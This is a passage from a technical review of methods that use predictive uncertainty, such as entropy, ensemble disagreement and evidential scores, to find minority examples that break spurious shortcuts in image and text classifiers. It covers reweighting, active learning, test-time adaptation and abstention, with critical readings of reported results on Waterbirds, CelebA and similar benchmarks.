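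Stone and colleagues' other measures improved less. The average difference between grey and colour images in the share of a class that the network recognised fell only from 13.1 to 12.1 percentage points. The mean of this difference and the corresponding difference in false alarms fell from 7.2 to 6.2 points, which implies that the false-alarm difference fell from about 1.3 points to 0.3. The weighted network was much less likely to put an image in the wrong class because of its colour, but it was hardly better at recognising conflicting images. If the recognition gap always favours aligned images, accuracy on conflicting images, which is the quantity closest to worst-group accuracy, rose from about 82% to 83%.

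In a second version of the data, Stone and colleagues turned 5% of each class grey, so that grey images were rare but colour did not indicate the class. They report that the recognition gap between the two types of image fell from 1.8 points to 0.6. However, the rates printed beside those figures are 92.1% and 91.6% for the ordinary network and 93.6% and 93.0% for the weighted one. By those rates, recognition improved for both types of image, but the gap went from 0.5 points to 0.6.

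They also trained an ordinary and a weighted face detector on celebrity photographs and tested both on a more diverse collection. The weighted detector found more faces in the groups on which the ordinary one did worst, but it trained for 120 passes through the data, compared with 30 for the ordinary one. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the weights from the effects of sampling and longer training.

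Increasing $\kappa$ beyond its best value made the face detector worse. Stone and colleagues suspect overfitting, because giving an image a weight of five is much like training on five copies of it. The few repeated images may also not represent the rest of their group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) changed the data split so that minority examples differed between training and test sets, and existing robust methods consistently failed. Gains on the standard Waterbirds split could therefore overstate how well a retrained classifier handles new minority images.

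### Sharpening the sampled predictions

In 2023, Stone and colleagues tested the weighted loss on three harder data sets and proposed an alternative. Biased MNIST contains digits in a grid with several shortcuts at once, including colour, texture and size. COCO-on-Places contains objects pasted onto scenes, with most zebras in a desert. Biased Action Recognition consists of real photographs in which, for example, most climbers are on snowy mountains.

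Their alternative, posterior sharpening, adjusts only the classification layers of each weight sample. It adds a second loss,

$$L_s = -\log p^{(m)}_{\hat y},$$

where $\hat y$ is the class predicted by the average of all samples and $p^{(m)}_{\hat y}$ is the probability that sample $m$ gives to it. Minimising this loss makes the samples agree. Each image keeps its uncertainty weight, so the uncertain images have the most influence. Stone and colleagues hope that the samples will reach agreement by relying less on the shortcut.

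Agreement helps only if the samples agree on the correct class. Suppose three samples classify a waterbird on land as a landbird, two classify it correctly, and their average prediction is landbird. The sharpening loss then pulls the two correct samples towards the wrong answer. Stone and colleagues recognise this danger and keep the ordinary loss, which pulls towards the recorded label. When the gradients of the two losses conflict, their procedure picks one at random and removes the part of it that opposes the other. With two classes and a single image, the conflicting gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so this removes the chosen gradient completely. The update would then move towards the wrong answer about half the time.

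The table shows accuracy on test sets where the planted shortcuts no longer predict the label. OccamResNet, a network designed to favour simple solutions and small image regions, does not use uncertainty between weight samples.

| Method | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places | Biased Action Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.8% | 35.6% | 51.3% |
| Uncertainty-weighted loss | 34.4% | 34.4% | 52.1% |
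| Sharpening | 38.6% | 34.9% | 53.9% |
| OccamResNet | 65.0% | 43.4% | 52.6% |

The weighted loss did worse than ordinary training on two of the three data sets. On COCO-on-Places, the sampled network reached only 33.0% before any weighting, 2.6 points below ordinary training, and weighting recovered 1.4 of those points. On the action photographs, the sampled network scored 52.7% without weights, and weighting slightly reduced its accuracy.

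Sharpening did better than the weighted loss on all three, but it improved only slightly on ordinary training, and OccamResNet did far better on the first two. A smaller gap between groups can also be misleading. For the texture shortcut in Biased MNIST, sharpening reduced the gap between majority and minority accuracy from 43.7 points to 26.0, but most of that reduction came from a 14.8-point drop in majority accuracy. Minority accuracy rose by only 2.9 points.

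### Evidential Alignment

Sampling many sets of weights is expensive. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* proposes a method that estimates uncertainty from one network. For each class $k$, the network's last layer produces a non-negative number $e_k$, called evidence. With $K$ classes, the method calculates

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

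The numbers $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities. Its mean is the prediction $p_k$, and $u$ is the uncertainty. Training minimizes the ordinary loss on $p_k$ plus a penalty for moving away from the distribution that represents no evidence, which discourages overconfidence.

This uncertainty differs from predictive entropy, as an example with two classes shows.

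| Evidence for landbird and waterbird | Probability of landbird | Predictive entropy | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 0.90 | 0.47 bits | 0.20 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 0.11 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 |

A picture with strong evidence for both classes has the maximum entropy but the lowest $u$ of the three, because $u$ depends only on the total evidence and not on whether that evidence conflicts. Minority images could still have a high $u$ if the network finds little evidence in them for either class. On coloured digits, a plot of the network's features did show high uncertainty around the minority groups.

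The second stage retrains only the last layer on held-out data, drawing equally from each class. A second penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one. Images that the first network classified correctly have a weight of 1, and misclassified images have a weight of $u$. Because $u$ can never exceed 1, the printed formula never gives misclassified images more weight than correctly classified ones, although that is the stated aim. An image with evidence of 8 for the wrong class and 0 for the right one would have a weight of 0.2. The lower weight might protect against wrong labels, but it also reduces the influence of confidently misclassified minority images. The code may differ from the formula.

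The method nevertheless raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 84.4% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the choice of held-out data can explain much of this gain. The method retrains on half of the validation set, which in full contains 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. Sampling the two classes equally therefore gives four groups of nearly equal size, so the background no longer predicts the label. Deep feature reweighting, which deliberately retrains the last layer on balanced groups, reached 92.9% on Waterbirds.

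The CelebA validation set is not balanced in this way, since only 6% of its blond people are men. Weighting the two hair colours equally probably helps there, because blond people are a small part of the data. The CelebA ablation shows that class balancing and the two penalties both contribute, but it does not include a version without the uncertainty weight.

The method also has the highest worst-group accuracy of those compared on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, at 73.6% against 72.7% for deep feature reweighting. By the published counts, the test set has only 54 images without a medical finding, divided among six combinations of race and sex, or about nine per group. If the worst group is one of these, a single image changes its accuracy by about 11 points, so a 0.9-point difference is weak evidence that the method is better.

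### Comparison with current methods

Evidential Alignment chooses its settings by worst-class accuracy, so it needs no group labels, even for validation. *NeuronTune* (2025) also needs none. The table compares worst-group accuracy with clean labels on four benchmarks. Automatic feature reweighting retrains the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples. The bias amplification training method first exaggerates a network's reliance on the shortcut, then gives more weight to the examples it gets wrong.

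| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| *Learning from Failure* | None | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| *Just Train Twice* | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | Validation | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| Bias amplification | None | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% |
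| Li and colleagues | None | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| Evidential Alignment | None | 92.2% | 84.4% | 74.5% | 80.2% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.8% | 81.8% |

Evidential Alignment has the best results among the methods without group labels, but the method of Li and colleagues is within 1.4 points on every benchmark and does not estimate uncertainty. It uses the recorded label and the distance to each class average, so it can find a minority image even if the classifier is confidently wrong about it. It also learns its transformation from the validation set, so on Waterbirds it benefits from that set's balanced backgrounds. Bias amplification relies on the classifier's errors and comes within about five points of Evidential Alignment on every benchmark. These results give little reason to think that estimating uncertainty is necessary for high worst-group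 accuracy when labels are clean.

With clean labels, END scores 82.8% on Waterbirds, now well behind the leading methods, and 82.6% on CelebA, close to them. END had its advantage under label noise, which the experiments with Evidential Alignment and the method of Li and colleagues did not add. Jo and colleagues tested noisy labels and report better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods under both evenly spread and concentrated noise. Their method trains the classifier once, while END trains two full networks, but their method needs a validation set with group labels to compute its weights.

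## Active learning: choosing uncertain examples to label

The retraining methods above start from data that someone has already labelled. In active learning most of the data has no labels, and a person labels only the examples that a selection rule picks out. The rule can't use loss, which depends on the label, so researchers usually select by uncertainty. The standard loop has five steps:

1. Label a small seed set and train a network on it.
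2. Run the network on a large pool of unlabelled examples.
3. Select the examples with the most uncertain predictions.
4. Have a person label them, and add them to the training set.
5. Retrain, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

Active learning removes one obstacle to ranking examples by entropy, because the network has not trained on the unlabelled pool and so cannot have memorised it.

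Three selection rules are common. Entropy selection takes the examples with the highest entropy, least-confidence selection takes those whose most probable class has the lowest probability, and margin selection takes those with the smallest gap between the two most probable classes. With two classes, all three rules rank examples identically, because as the larger probability $q$ rises from 0.5 to 1, the margin $2q-1$ grows and entropy falls. With three classes the rankings can differ. Margin selection takes an example with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 (margin 0, entropy 1.12 bits) before one with 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 (margin 0.25, entropy 1.5 bits), while entropy selection takes them in the opposite order.

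### Waterbirds from a few hundred labels

In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) compared least-confidence selection with random selection on four data sets. Two of them, Waterbirds and Treeperson, have a known shortcut. Treeperson contains unedited photographs, and the task is to say whether a person is present. Most training pictures with people also show a building, most of those without people show a tree, and 9% of the 8,140 training pictures break this pattern. The other two are iWildCam, which contains camera-trap photographs of animals in 182 classes, and Amazon reviews, where the task is to predict the star rating.

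For images they used a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled photographs, and for reviews they used the language model RoBERTa-Large. In each round they started again from the pretrained weights and trained until the loss fell to 0.1% of its initial value, so they didn't need a labelled validation set. The last column of the table gives the number of labels random selection needed divided by the number uncertainty selection needed to reach the same accuracy.

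| Data | Seed set | Labels added | Per round | Accuracy gain over random | Label ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40 | 320 | 5 | 11 points | 5 |
| Treeperson | 40 | 320 | 5 | 2 points | 1.6 |
| iWildCam | 182 | 1,456 | 20 | 9 points | 1.8 |
| Amazon | 10 | 90 | 2 | 1 point | 1.3 |

On Waterbirds, accuracy on conflicting images rose by 25 points. Half of the validation images conflict, so that gain alone would raise the average by 12.5 points, and accuracy on the aligned images probably fell by about three points. A smaller experiment used twelve different seed sets of 32 images and selected 64 images to label. Average accuracy was 69.9% with random selection and 85.6% with uncertainty selection.

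A random seed set of 40 would contain two conflicting images on average, and about one such set in eight would contain none. From that start, uncertainty selection heavily over-selected the conflicting images the method is meant to find, both landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Tamkin and colleagues found that selection with the pretrained network did not simply follow the class, although the simplified theory of early training had suggested that entropy might pick out the rarer class. When they varied the share of aligned images from 50% to 95%, both the over-selection and the gain in accuracy grew as conflicting images became rarer.

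The rule also over-selected conflicting pictures on Treeperson, but accuracy on them stayed at roughly 40% to 50%. A person in a street scene can be small or half hidden, and a few hundred labels may not be enough to learn the core feature, even when many of them are well chosen.

These uncertainties come from a single network, so the results support the use of entropy but do not bear on disagreement between ensemble members.

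### What pretraining contributes

Tamkin and colleagues compared three pretrained image networks with versions trained from random weights, across a range of training settings. Without pretraining, the gains from uncertainty selection disappeared, and it sometimes did harm. On Waterbirds, a network without pretraining over-selected pictures with water backgrounds, whichever bird they showed. Only 26% of the training pictures have water backgrounds, so this network's uncertainty apparently reflected the rarer background. In the two-cue model, a conflict between the cues barely changes the uncertainty of a network whose core weight is near zero.

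The results also depended on the amount and kind of pretraining. With a network pretrained on a smaller photograph collection, choosing uncertain examples did no better than random selection on iWildCam. A vision transformer, which is a different type of image network and had a shorter pretraining run, over-selected conflicting Treeperson pictures less and gained less. Even with the well-pretrained networks, choosing uncertain examples matched or did worse than random selection on microscope images of tumour tissue and on satellite photographs, both of which look very different from the pretraining pictures.

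Tamkin and colleagues' proposed explanation is that pretraining makes both the core feature and the shortcut linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of the network's internal features is enough to identify each of them. To test this, they trained a linear classifier on those features to identify both the bird and the background, with equal numbers of training pictures from the four groups. The classifier averaged 40.2% on pretrained features and 31.1% on features from a network without pretraining, compared with 25% for guessing.

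That difference looks small because landbirds on land dominate the published averages, which match those obtained by weighting each group by its share of the Waterbirds training set. Weighting the groups equally gives 47% and 28%. For waterbirds on land alone, the figures are 63% and 19%.

However, the test does not establish that pretraining made the bird easier to identify. A classifier that always identified the background correctly but guessed the bird would score 50%, more than either network did. Training a separate classifier for each feature would have settled the question. A plot of the internal features offers some support for the explanation, because the pretrained network placed many conflicting images near other images of the same kind of bird, and the first ten images selected lay along the boundary between the two kinds.

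The comparison also doesn't show that pretraining is necessary. A large network that starts from random weights can learn little about birds from 360 pictures. With many more labels, it might learn enough for both cues to affect its predictions, and Tamkin and colleagues say that other remedies for a poor start may work.

### Selecting by disagreement

*Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?* (Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian et al., 2021) selects examples by mutual information, a rule known as BALD, because entropy may select examples that are merely noisy. It uses generated images of the letters "a" and "d" in red or blue, with two kinds of bias. In the first, each letter appears mostly in its own colour, so colour is a shortcut for identifying the letter. In the second, one colour is equally rare for both letters, so colour carries no information about the letter.

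They used VGG-16, an older image network, pretrained on ImageNet. They ran it 20 times on each image with dropout to get varied predictions. They added 50 labels per round and reset the weights after each round. The table shows results on a balanced test set once 10% of the data had labels, averaged over three runs. The gap is the difference in accuracy between red and blue letters, in percentage points.

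| Selection | Shortcut: gap | Shortcut: accuracy | Rare colour: gap | Rare colour: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.7 | 87.2% | 4.7 | 88.5% |
| Equal numbers of each colour | 10.3 | 86.9% | 2.4 | 90.7% |
| Mutual information | 3.6 | 91.7% | 2.1 | 94.1% |

Selecting examples by mutual information worked best throughout, even though it used no information about colour. When one colour was rare, it closed the gap about as well as deliberately balancing the colours did. When colour was a shortcut for identifying the letter, it did far better than balancing, but balancing shouldn't be expected to help there, because taking equal numbers of red and blue letters leaves the link between colour and letter intact.

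The accuracy gap between red and blue letters is also a poor measure of reliance on a shortcut. A classifier that used only colour would get one class right and the other wrong within each colour, so both colours would score 50% and the gap would be zero. Overall accuracy on the balanced test set is a better measure, and it rose by 4.4 points. If all of that gain came from conflicting images, which make up half of the test set, accuracy on them rose by about nine points.

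Branchaud-Charron and colleagues do not report how many conflicting images the rule selected, and they did not run entropy selection for comparison. They also designed the data to exclude labelling errors and noise, the conditions in which mutual information should have an advantage over entropy. They also tested the rule combined with gradient reversal, a training method that uses colour labels to remove colour from the network's internal features. The combination cut the shortcut gap to 1.3 points but lowered accuracy by about a point.

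### Adding a few examples to a large labelled set

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, began with 4,500 labelled examples and added 500 in batches of 100. They used a pretrained ResNet-18 for images and BERT, a pretrained language model, for text. On average, 35.8% of the examples selected by least confidence belonged to minority groups, compared with 3.6% for random selection. CoreSet, which ignores uncertainty and picks examples far from the labelled ones in the network's feature space, reached 54.4%.

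Chew and Wang argue that such a small addition has little effect. If 5% of the first 4,500 examples conflict with the shortcut, adding 500 at 35.8% raises the share only to about 8%, and a large network can memorise the added examples. Their results only partly support this argument. On Dominoes, where each picture pairs an object with a digit that usually predicts the object, minority accuracy was 25.4% after random selection and 40.6% after least-confidence selection. On a version of the toxic-comment data, the figures were 40.1% and 40.3%.

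Their remedy keeps the new examples separate. With $L_0$ for the loss on the original labelled set and $L_q$ for the loss on a newly selected batch, the first round minimises

$$L_0(\theta) + L_q\big(\theta - \eta\,\nabla L_0(\theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ for a step size. The second term is low only if a training step on the old data also leaves the network accurate on the new batch, which discourages steps that strengthen the shortcut. Later rounds add a similar term for each batch.

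On the toxic comments, this raised minority accuracy to 49.2% with random selection, 58.0% with least confidence and 63.1% with CoreSet. Random selection therefore produced half of the improvement that least confidence did, and the other half depended on how the examples were chosen. CoreSet, which does not use uncertainty, did better than least confidence.

### Confident errors in text

Active learning also misses confident errors, as *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) pointed out. *ALVIN* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2024) applies this objection to shortcuts such as treating negation as a sign of contradiction.

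Korakakis and colleagues tested BERT on six language tasks, labelling 10% of each pool. Selecting examples by entropy gave an average accuracy of 78.2% on data from the same source, compared with 76.5% for random selection. On data from a different source, the averages were 64.9% and 64.7%. Their own method, which reached 69.4% on the data from a different source, finds pool examples whose features lie between those of minority and majority examples of the same class, then selects the most uncertain of these. The examples it chose had an average entropy of 0.123, about the same as random examples (0.121) and half that of examples chosen by entropy (0.239). But they calculated these entropies with a network trained on the whole data set, which may have given low entropy to examples that had high entropy under the network used for selection.

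Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, measured whether selection recovers a group missing from the seed set. One task was to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of a collection of social media comments. The seed set had 50 such comments, all directed at Muslims, and 50 other comments, so the target of the abuse was a shortcut that perfectly predicted the label. A second task was to find world and sports news, starting from world news alone. They used DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, added 1,000 labels in ten rounds, and repeated each experiment 25 times. The table gives recall on the test data in percent. Discriminative selection trains a second classifier to tell labelled from unlabelled texts, then picks the unlabelled texts that look least like the labelled ones.

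| Selection | Sports news (absent from seed) | Other religions (absent from seed) | Muslims (in seed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56 | 17 | 49 |
| Least confidence | 90 | 2 | 10 |
| Mutual information | 87 | 9 | 23 |
| Discriminative | 91 | 55 | 53 |

On the news data, uncertainty selection recovered the missing group easily. On hate speech, it did worse than random selection, even though the network was pretrained. Silcock and Löwe argue that uncertainty selection rarely picks examples from the missing groups because the classifier is wrongly sure that they don't belong to the class.

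The reported counts suggest that this is only part of the reason. Least confidence selected 69 hateful comments, of which about 27 (39%) were about the missing religions, whereas random selection would find about eight. The signal had a lift of about 3.5 for the missing groups, though it favoured comments about Muslims more strongly. The resulting classifier performed badly on the missing groups, and its recall on the group in the seed set fell from 49% to 10%. About 930 of the 1,000 added comments were not hate speech against a religion, and many were presumably borderline cases. Training on so many of them may have led the classifier to predict hate speech against a religion too rarely.

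Both studies used fairly small language models. Active learning studies with larger pretrained models have addressed other questions. *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* (Gupte, Aklilu and Nirschl, 2024) used DINOv2 and OpenCLIP to study how to choose the first examples to label and how to balance uncertainty with variety. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B and CLIP to deal with rare classes.

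### Uncertainty in the wrong part of the image

In medical scans, entropy can be high for reasons unrelated to the task. Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation*, trained networks to outline the left caudate, a small structure deep in the brain, on synthetic scans. In half of the scans, an extra deformation made the caudate harder to outline. Selecting scans by their average entropy over the whole volume, about 2.2 million points, picked more of the ordinary scans and gave less accurate and less equal results than random selection. Averaging only over the region around the predicted caudate picked more of the deformed scans and reduced the difference in accuracy between the groups. The deformed scans were not rare, so the study provides evidence about a difficult group rather than a minority. An image classifier produces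 a single entropy value for the whole image, so its score cannot be restricted to a region in this way.

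## Where the signal fails

### Confident errors

A classifier that relies mainly on a shortcut can be confidently wrong about an example that conflicts with it, and ranking by entropy then puts that example near the bottom. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) found this pattern on Waterbirds in *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*. In test-time adaptation, a trained network keeps adjusting its weights on unlabelled test images. Many methods do this by lowering the entropy of the network's predictions. Several use only images whose predictions already have low entropy, on the assumption that confident predictions are mostly correct.

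Lee and colleagues sorted the test images in a 50-layer network's worst group into four bands by entropy and found that the network was least accurate in the band where it was most confident. Heat maps of very confident predictions indicated that the network relied mainly on the bird when it was right and more on the background when it was wrong.

They also ranked the group's images from most to least confident and averaged the error rate over all possible cut-offs, which gave 56.3%. A random ranking would have averaged about 35%, the network's error rate on this group before adaptation. Within the group, low entropy was therefore a sign of error. A high-entropy list would over-represent the minority images that the network already classifies correctly and leave out many that it gets wrong.

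To explain this, Lee and colleagues treat an image as a list of factors. Some, such as the object's shape, go with the label in both training and testing, while others, such as the background, do so only in training. They then work out what happens when a linear classifier lowers its entropy on one image. In the notation of the two-cue model, the weights on bird and background change by

$$(\Delta w_c,\ \Delta w_s) = k\,\hat y\,(c,\ a),$$

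where $\hat y$ is $+1$ if the classifier predicts "waterbird" and $-1$ if it predicts "landbird", and $k$ is positive. For a waterbird on land, $c=1$ and $a=-1$. If the classifier calls it a landbird, the bird's weight falls and the background's weight rises by the same amount, so the mistake strengthens the shortcut that caused it. If the classifier gets it right, both changes are reversed. The factor $k$ shrinks at extreme confidence. At a score of 5.9 it is about a twelfth of its value at a score of 1, so in this model moderately confident mistakes do most of the harm.

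### Destroying the shape of the object

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to test whether a prediction depends on the object's shape. They cut the image into 16 patches, shuffle them, and measure how far the probability of the predicted class falls. A large fall suggests that the prediction depended on shape. Their method, DeYO, adapts only on images with low entropy and a large fall. When they ranked the worst group by the size of the fall instead of by entropy, the average error dropped from 56.3% to 14.8%. On Waterbirds, removing the low-entropy condition raised DeYO's score from 73.1% to 76.0%, so the entropy filter was making the selection worse there.

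The test is used to choose which images to trust, but it might also help to find minority images. The table shows what happens in the two-cue model when we delete the bird cue and keep the background. The last column is the change in the probability of the class the classifier first predicted.

| Shortcut weight | Core weight | Picture | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Aligned | −0.22 |
| 1 | 2 | Conflicting, classified correctly | −0.46 |
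| 2 | 1 | Aligned | −0.07 |
| 2 | 1 | Aligned, distant bird in fog | −0.07 |
| 2 | 1 | Conflicting, misclassified | +0.15 |
| 6 | 0.1 | Aligned | −0.0002 |
| 6 | 0.1 | Conflicting, misclassified | +0.0003 |

With weights of 2 and 1, removing the bird makes the classifier more certain about the misclassified picture, because the bird was evidence against the prediction. Removing it from the foggy picture, which has slightly higher entropy, makes the classifier less certain. The test therefore separates two pictures that are hard to tell apart by entropy. With weights of 6 and 0.1, the changes are too small to use, because a classifier that ignores the bird gives almost the same output with or without it.

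In practice, shuffling disturbs the background as well as the shape. Using it also requires knowing that shape is the core feature. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a correct prediction based on a local detail would survive shuffling and so look untrustworthy.

*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, a 2026 follow-up by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, adds a second test. Their method, DualTTA, randomly alters the averages and spreads of the network's early features, which imitates a change in colour, texture or contrast. If a prediction changes a lot under shuffling but little under this style change, DualTTA treats it as probably correct and lowers its entropy. If the reverse holds, it treats the prediction as probably wrong and raises its entropy. The table gives each study's own measurements of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

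| Method | Lee and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Tent (lowers entropy on all images) | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| EATA (low-entropy images only) | 52.4% | 52.2% |
| SAR (low-entropy images only) | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| DeYO (low entropy and shape test) | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| DualTTA (shape and style tests) | | 72.5% |

All three methods that rely on entropy alone lowered accuracy by about 8 to 13 points, and restricting them to low-entropy images did not help. DualTTA beats DeYO by only half a point on Waterbirds, compared with 3.2 points on coloured digits. This may be because changing an image's style alters a colour shortcut but leaves a forest recognisable. A prediction based on the forest would then stay the same in both tests, and the method would ignore it.

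Nguyen and colleagues also checked the sorting on 50,000 noisy photographs. Of the predictions sorted as probably correct, 71% were correct, and of those sorted as probably wrong, 82% were wrong. The 82% is less impressive than it looks, because their unadapted networks got at least 64% of all images wrong at the strongest level of this noise.

### Abstaining when unsure

After training, a classifier can also use entropy to abstain when it is unsure and pass the case to a person. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five data sets with known shortcuts. As the classifier abstained more, its average accuracy on the remaining cases rose on all five, but its worst-group accuracy fell on CelebA and moved up and down on Waterbirds, CivilComments and a set of chest X-rays. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half the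 examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst. Confidence estimates from dropout gave similar results.

In the X-ray task, the classifier had to detect fluid around the lung, and the shortcut was a chest tube, a common treatment for that fluid. Patients with fluid but no tube may be undiagnosed, and if the classifier confidently clears them, no doctor sees the case.

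Jones and colleagues analyse the problem using the margin, which is the classifier's confidence, made negative if the prediction is wrong. Abstaining removes the margins nearest zero. They prove that if the distribution of margins is symmetric and meets a mild condition, as the normal distribution does, abstaining steadily raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily lowers it if it starts below.

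The table applies this to two groups whose margins follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier abstains when its confidence is below 1.

| Group | Share of data | Accuracy at first | Share abstained on | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | 95% | 26% | 99.5% |
| Minority | 5% | 40% | 67% | 32% |

The abstentions identify minority examples fairly well, with a recall of 67% and a lift of 2.4. But they include 74% of the minority examples that the classifier gets right and only 62% of those it gets wrong, so a signal that is useful for finding a group can still be misleading about the errors within it.

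On Waterbirds, the worst group's accuracy started above 50%, but the group's margins had a longer tail on the side of confident errors. The theorem requires symmetric margins, so it does not apply here, and accuracy rose and then fell as the classifier abstained more. Such a tail would also explain why Lee and colleagues found the lowest accuracy in the most confident band.

Abstaining can widen the gaps between groups even when it helps every group. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but abstains without regard to group. The real classifiers did worse on the worst group. A classifier can match the hypothetical one only if worst-group examples are highly concentrated near its decision boundary. If the worst group has a 40% error rate and the others 5%, margins near zero must be at least eight times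 as common in the worst group as in the others. Two normal distributions with equal spread and those error rates give a ratio of only 3.7.

Their remedy is to train the model with group distributionally robust optimisation before letting it abstain. Worst-group accuracy then rose on all five data sets as the model abstained more often. This training requires group labels, so it doesn't help someone who is using entropy because they lack those labels.

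### Ensemble members that share a shortcut

An ensemble can reveal a confident error if at least one member predicts a different class from the rest. Suppose each member independently has a 90% chance of learning only the background, and gives a probability of 0.99 to the class it predicts. When a picture's background suggests the wrong class, one differing prediction in an ensemble of five raises the predictive entropy from 0.08 to 0.73 bits. However, in 59% of such ensembles, all five members would have learned only the background. With 20 members, that figure falls to 12%, but a single differing prediction would raise the entropy to just 0.32 bits.

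The members of a real ensemble do not learn features independently of one another. As Wimmer and colleagues note, networks tend to learn the simplest representation that fits the training data, which is often the shortcut. New starting weights do not change which feature is simpler, so the chance of learning the shortcut may be close to 100% for every member. The growing agreement on the one-pixel shortcut may be an example of this.

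One can instead train the members to differ. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) proposes a method called D-BAT, in which members agree on the training data and disagree on a separate set of images from another distribution. If two members give a class probabilities $p$ and $q$, a natural measure of disagreement is the chance that answers drawn from them would differ:

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p).$$

Suppose one of the two models has learned to classify by background, and the separate set contains many pictures of waterbirds on land. The other model has to match the training labels but give different predictions from the first on those pictures. It can do both by learning to classify by the bird itself.

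This depends heavily on the separate images. If they come from a different camera, the partner can use the background to classify the training pictures and reverse its answer whenever it detects the other camera. It would then meet both requirements without learning anything about birds. *Agree to Disagree* acknowledges that the method fails when telling the two sets apart is easier than learning varied features, and that a poor choice of images can introduce a new shortcut.

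Training ensemble members to disagree also makes their disagreement harder to interpret. The training rewards them for disagreeing on every image in the separate set, including images whose cues agree, so high mutual information on that set is weak evidence that an image's cues conflict. One would have to look for minority examples in other data.

Wimmer and colleagues cite two further approaches. One adds a penalty to make members differ, and the other, from 2024, produces counterfactual images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Generated images remove the need to collect a suitable set, but if they carry recognisable traces of the generator, a member could use those traces in the same way as the camera.

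### Memorised examples

A classifier can also be correct and nearly certain about a minority image because it has memorised that image. The Waterbirds network trained by Sagawa and colleagues had memorised its minority training images by the end of training. Neither entropy nor loss can pick out such images, because both are close to zero for them.

Stopping early avoids this, but conflicting images have high entropy at different times, so no single stopping point works for all of them. Averaging predictions from several points in training covers more of these periods. Suppose a network gives the true class of a conflicting image a probability of 0.05 in half of its saved snapshots and 0.95 in the other half. Each snapshot's prediction has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, but the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. For an aligned image whose true class gets 0.95 in every snapshot,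 the entropy of the averaged prediction is still about 0.29 bits.

The average therefore picks out images that the network learned late, which include mislabelled images. A network that first predicts "landbird" for a mislabelled landbird and later memorises the wrong label produces the same sequence of probabilities. Averaging over training time loses some of entropy's resistance to label noise. The size of this loss depends on whether training stops before the network starts to memorise wrong labels.

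Scoring images that the network has not trained on avoids memorisation. Active learning does this automatically, and LaBonte and colleagues did it by searching a validation set. To search the training set itself, one can divide it into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, and repeat until every part has been scored. On Waterbirds, each network would train on about 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land and score the other 11. Using an ensemble of five for each part would require training 25 networks.

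A design that needs less compute trains ten ensemble members on random halves of the data and scores each image with the members that were not trained on it, about five on average. But each member would train on only about 28 images of waterbirds on land, so it might learn less about birds, which would weaken the signal.

Scoring held-out examples does not prevent confident errors either. Lee and colleagues tested their network on images left out of training, and the most confident predictions in the worst group were still the least accurate.

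### Other causes of high entropy

Other images that are hard to classify can displace minority images from a list ranked by entropy. In their 2023 paper, Stone and colleagues compared average uncertainty between groups on digits, pasted objects and action photographs. They measured uncertainty as the spread between weight samples, not as entropy. The planted shortcuts produced differences, but uncertainty also rose because some classes were small or varied. The action photographs include 163 of fishing, compared with 520 in the largest class, and "racing" covers runners, bicycles, motorcycles and many other vehicles. Stone and colleagues also suspect that the data contain shortcuts that nobody planted.

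Stone and colleagues accept this because their training method is meant to correct all such gaps at once, but in a search for minority examples the same behaviour produces false alarms. Their sampled network recognised racing better than any other action, at 78.0%, so any uncertainty caused by the variety of racing images would lead the search to a class that needs little help. A few such causes are enough to explain low precision. If 5% of images conflict with the shortcut, another 15% are hard for some other reason, and entropy flags both groups at the same rate and nothing else, precision is 25%.

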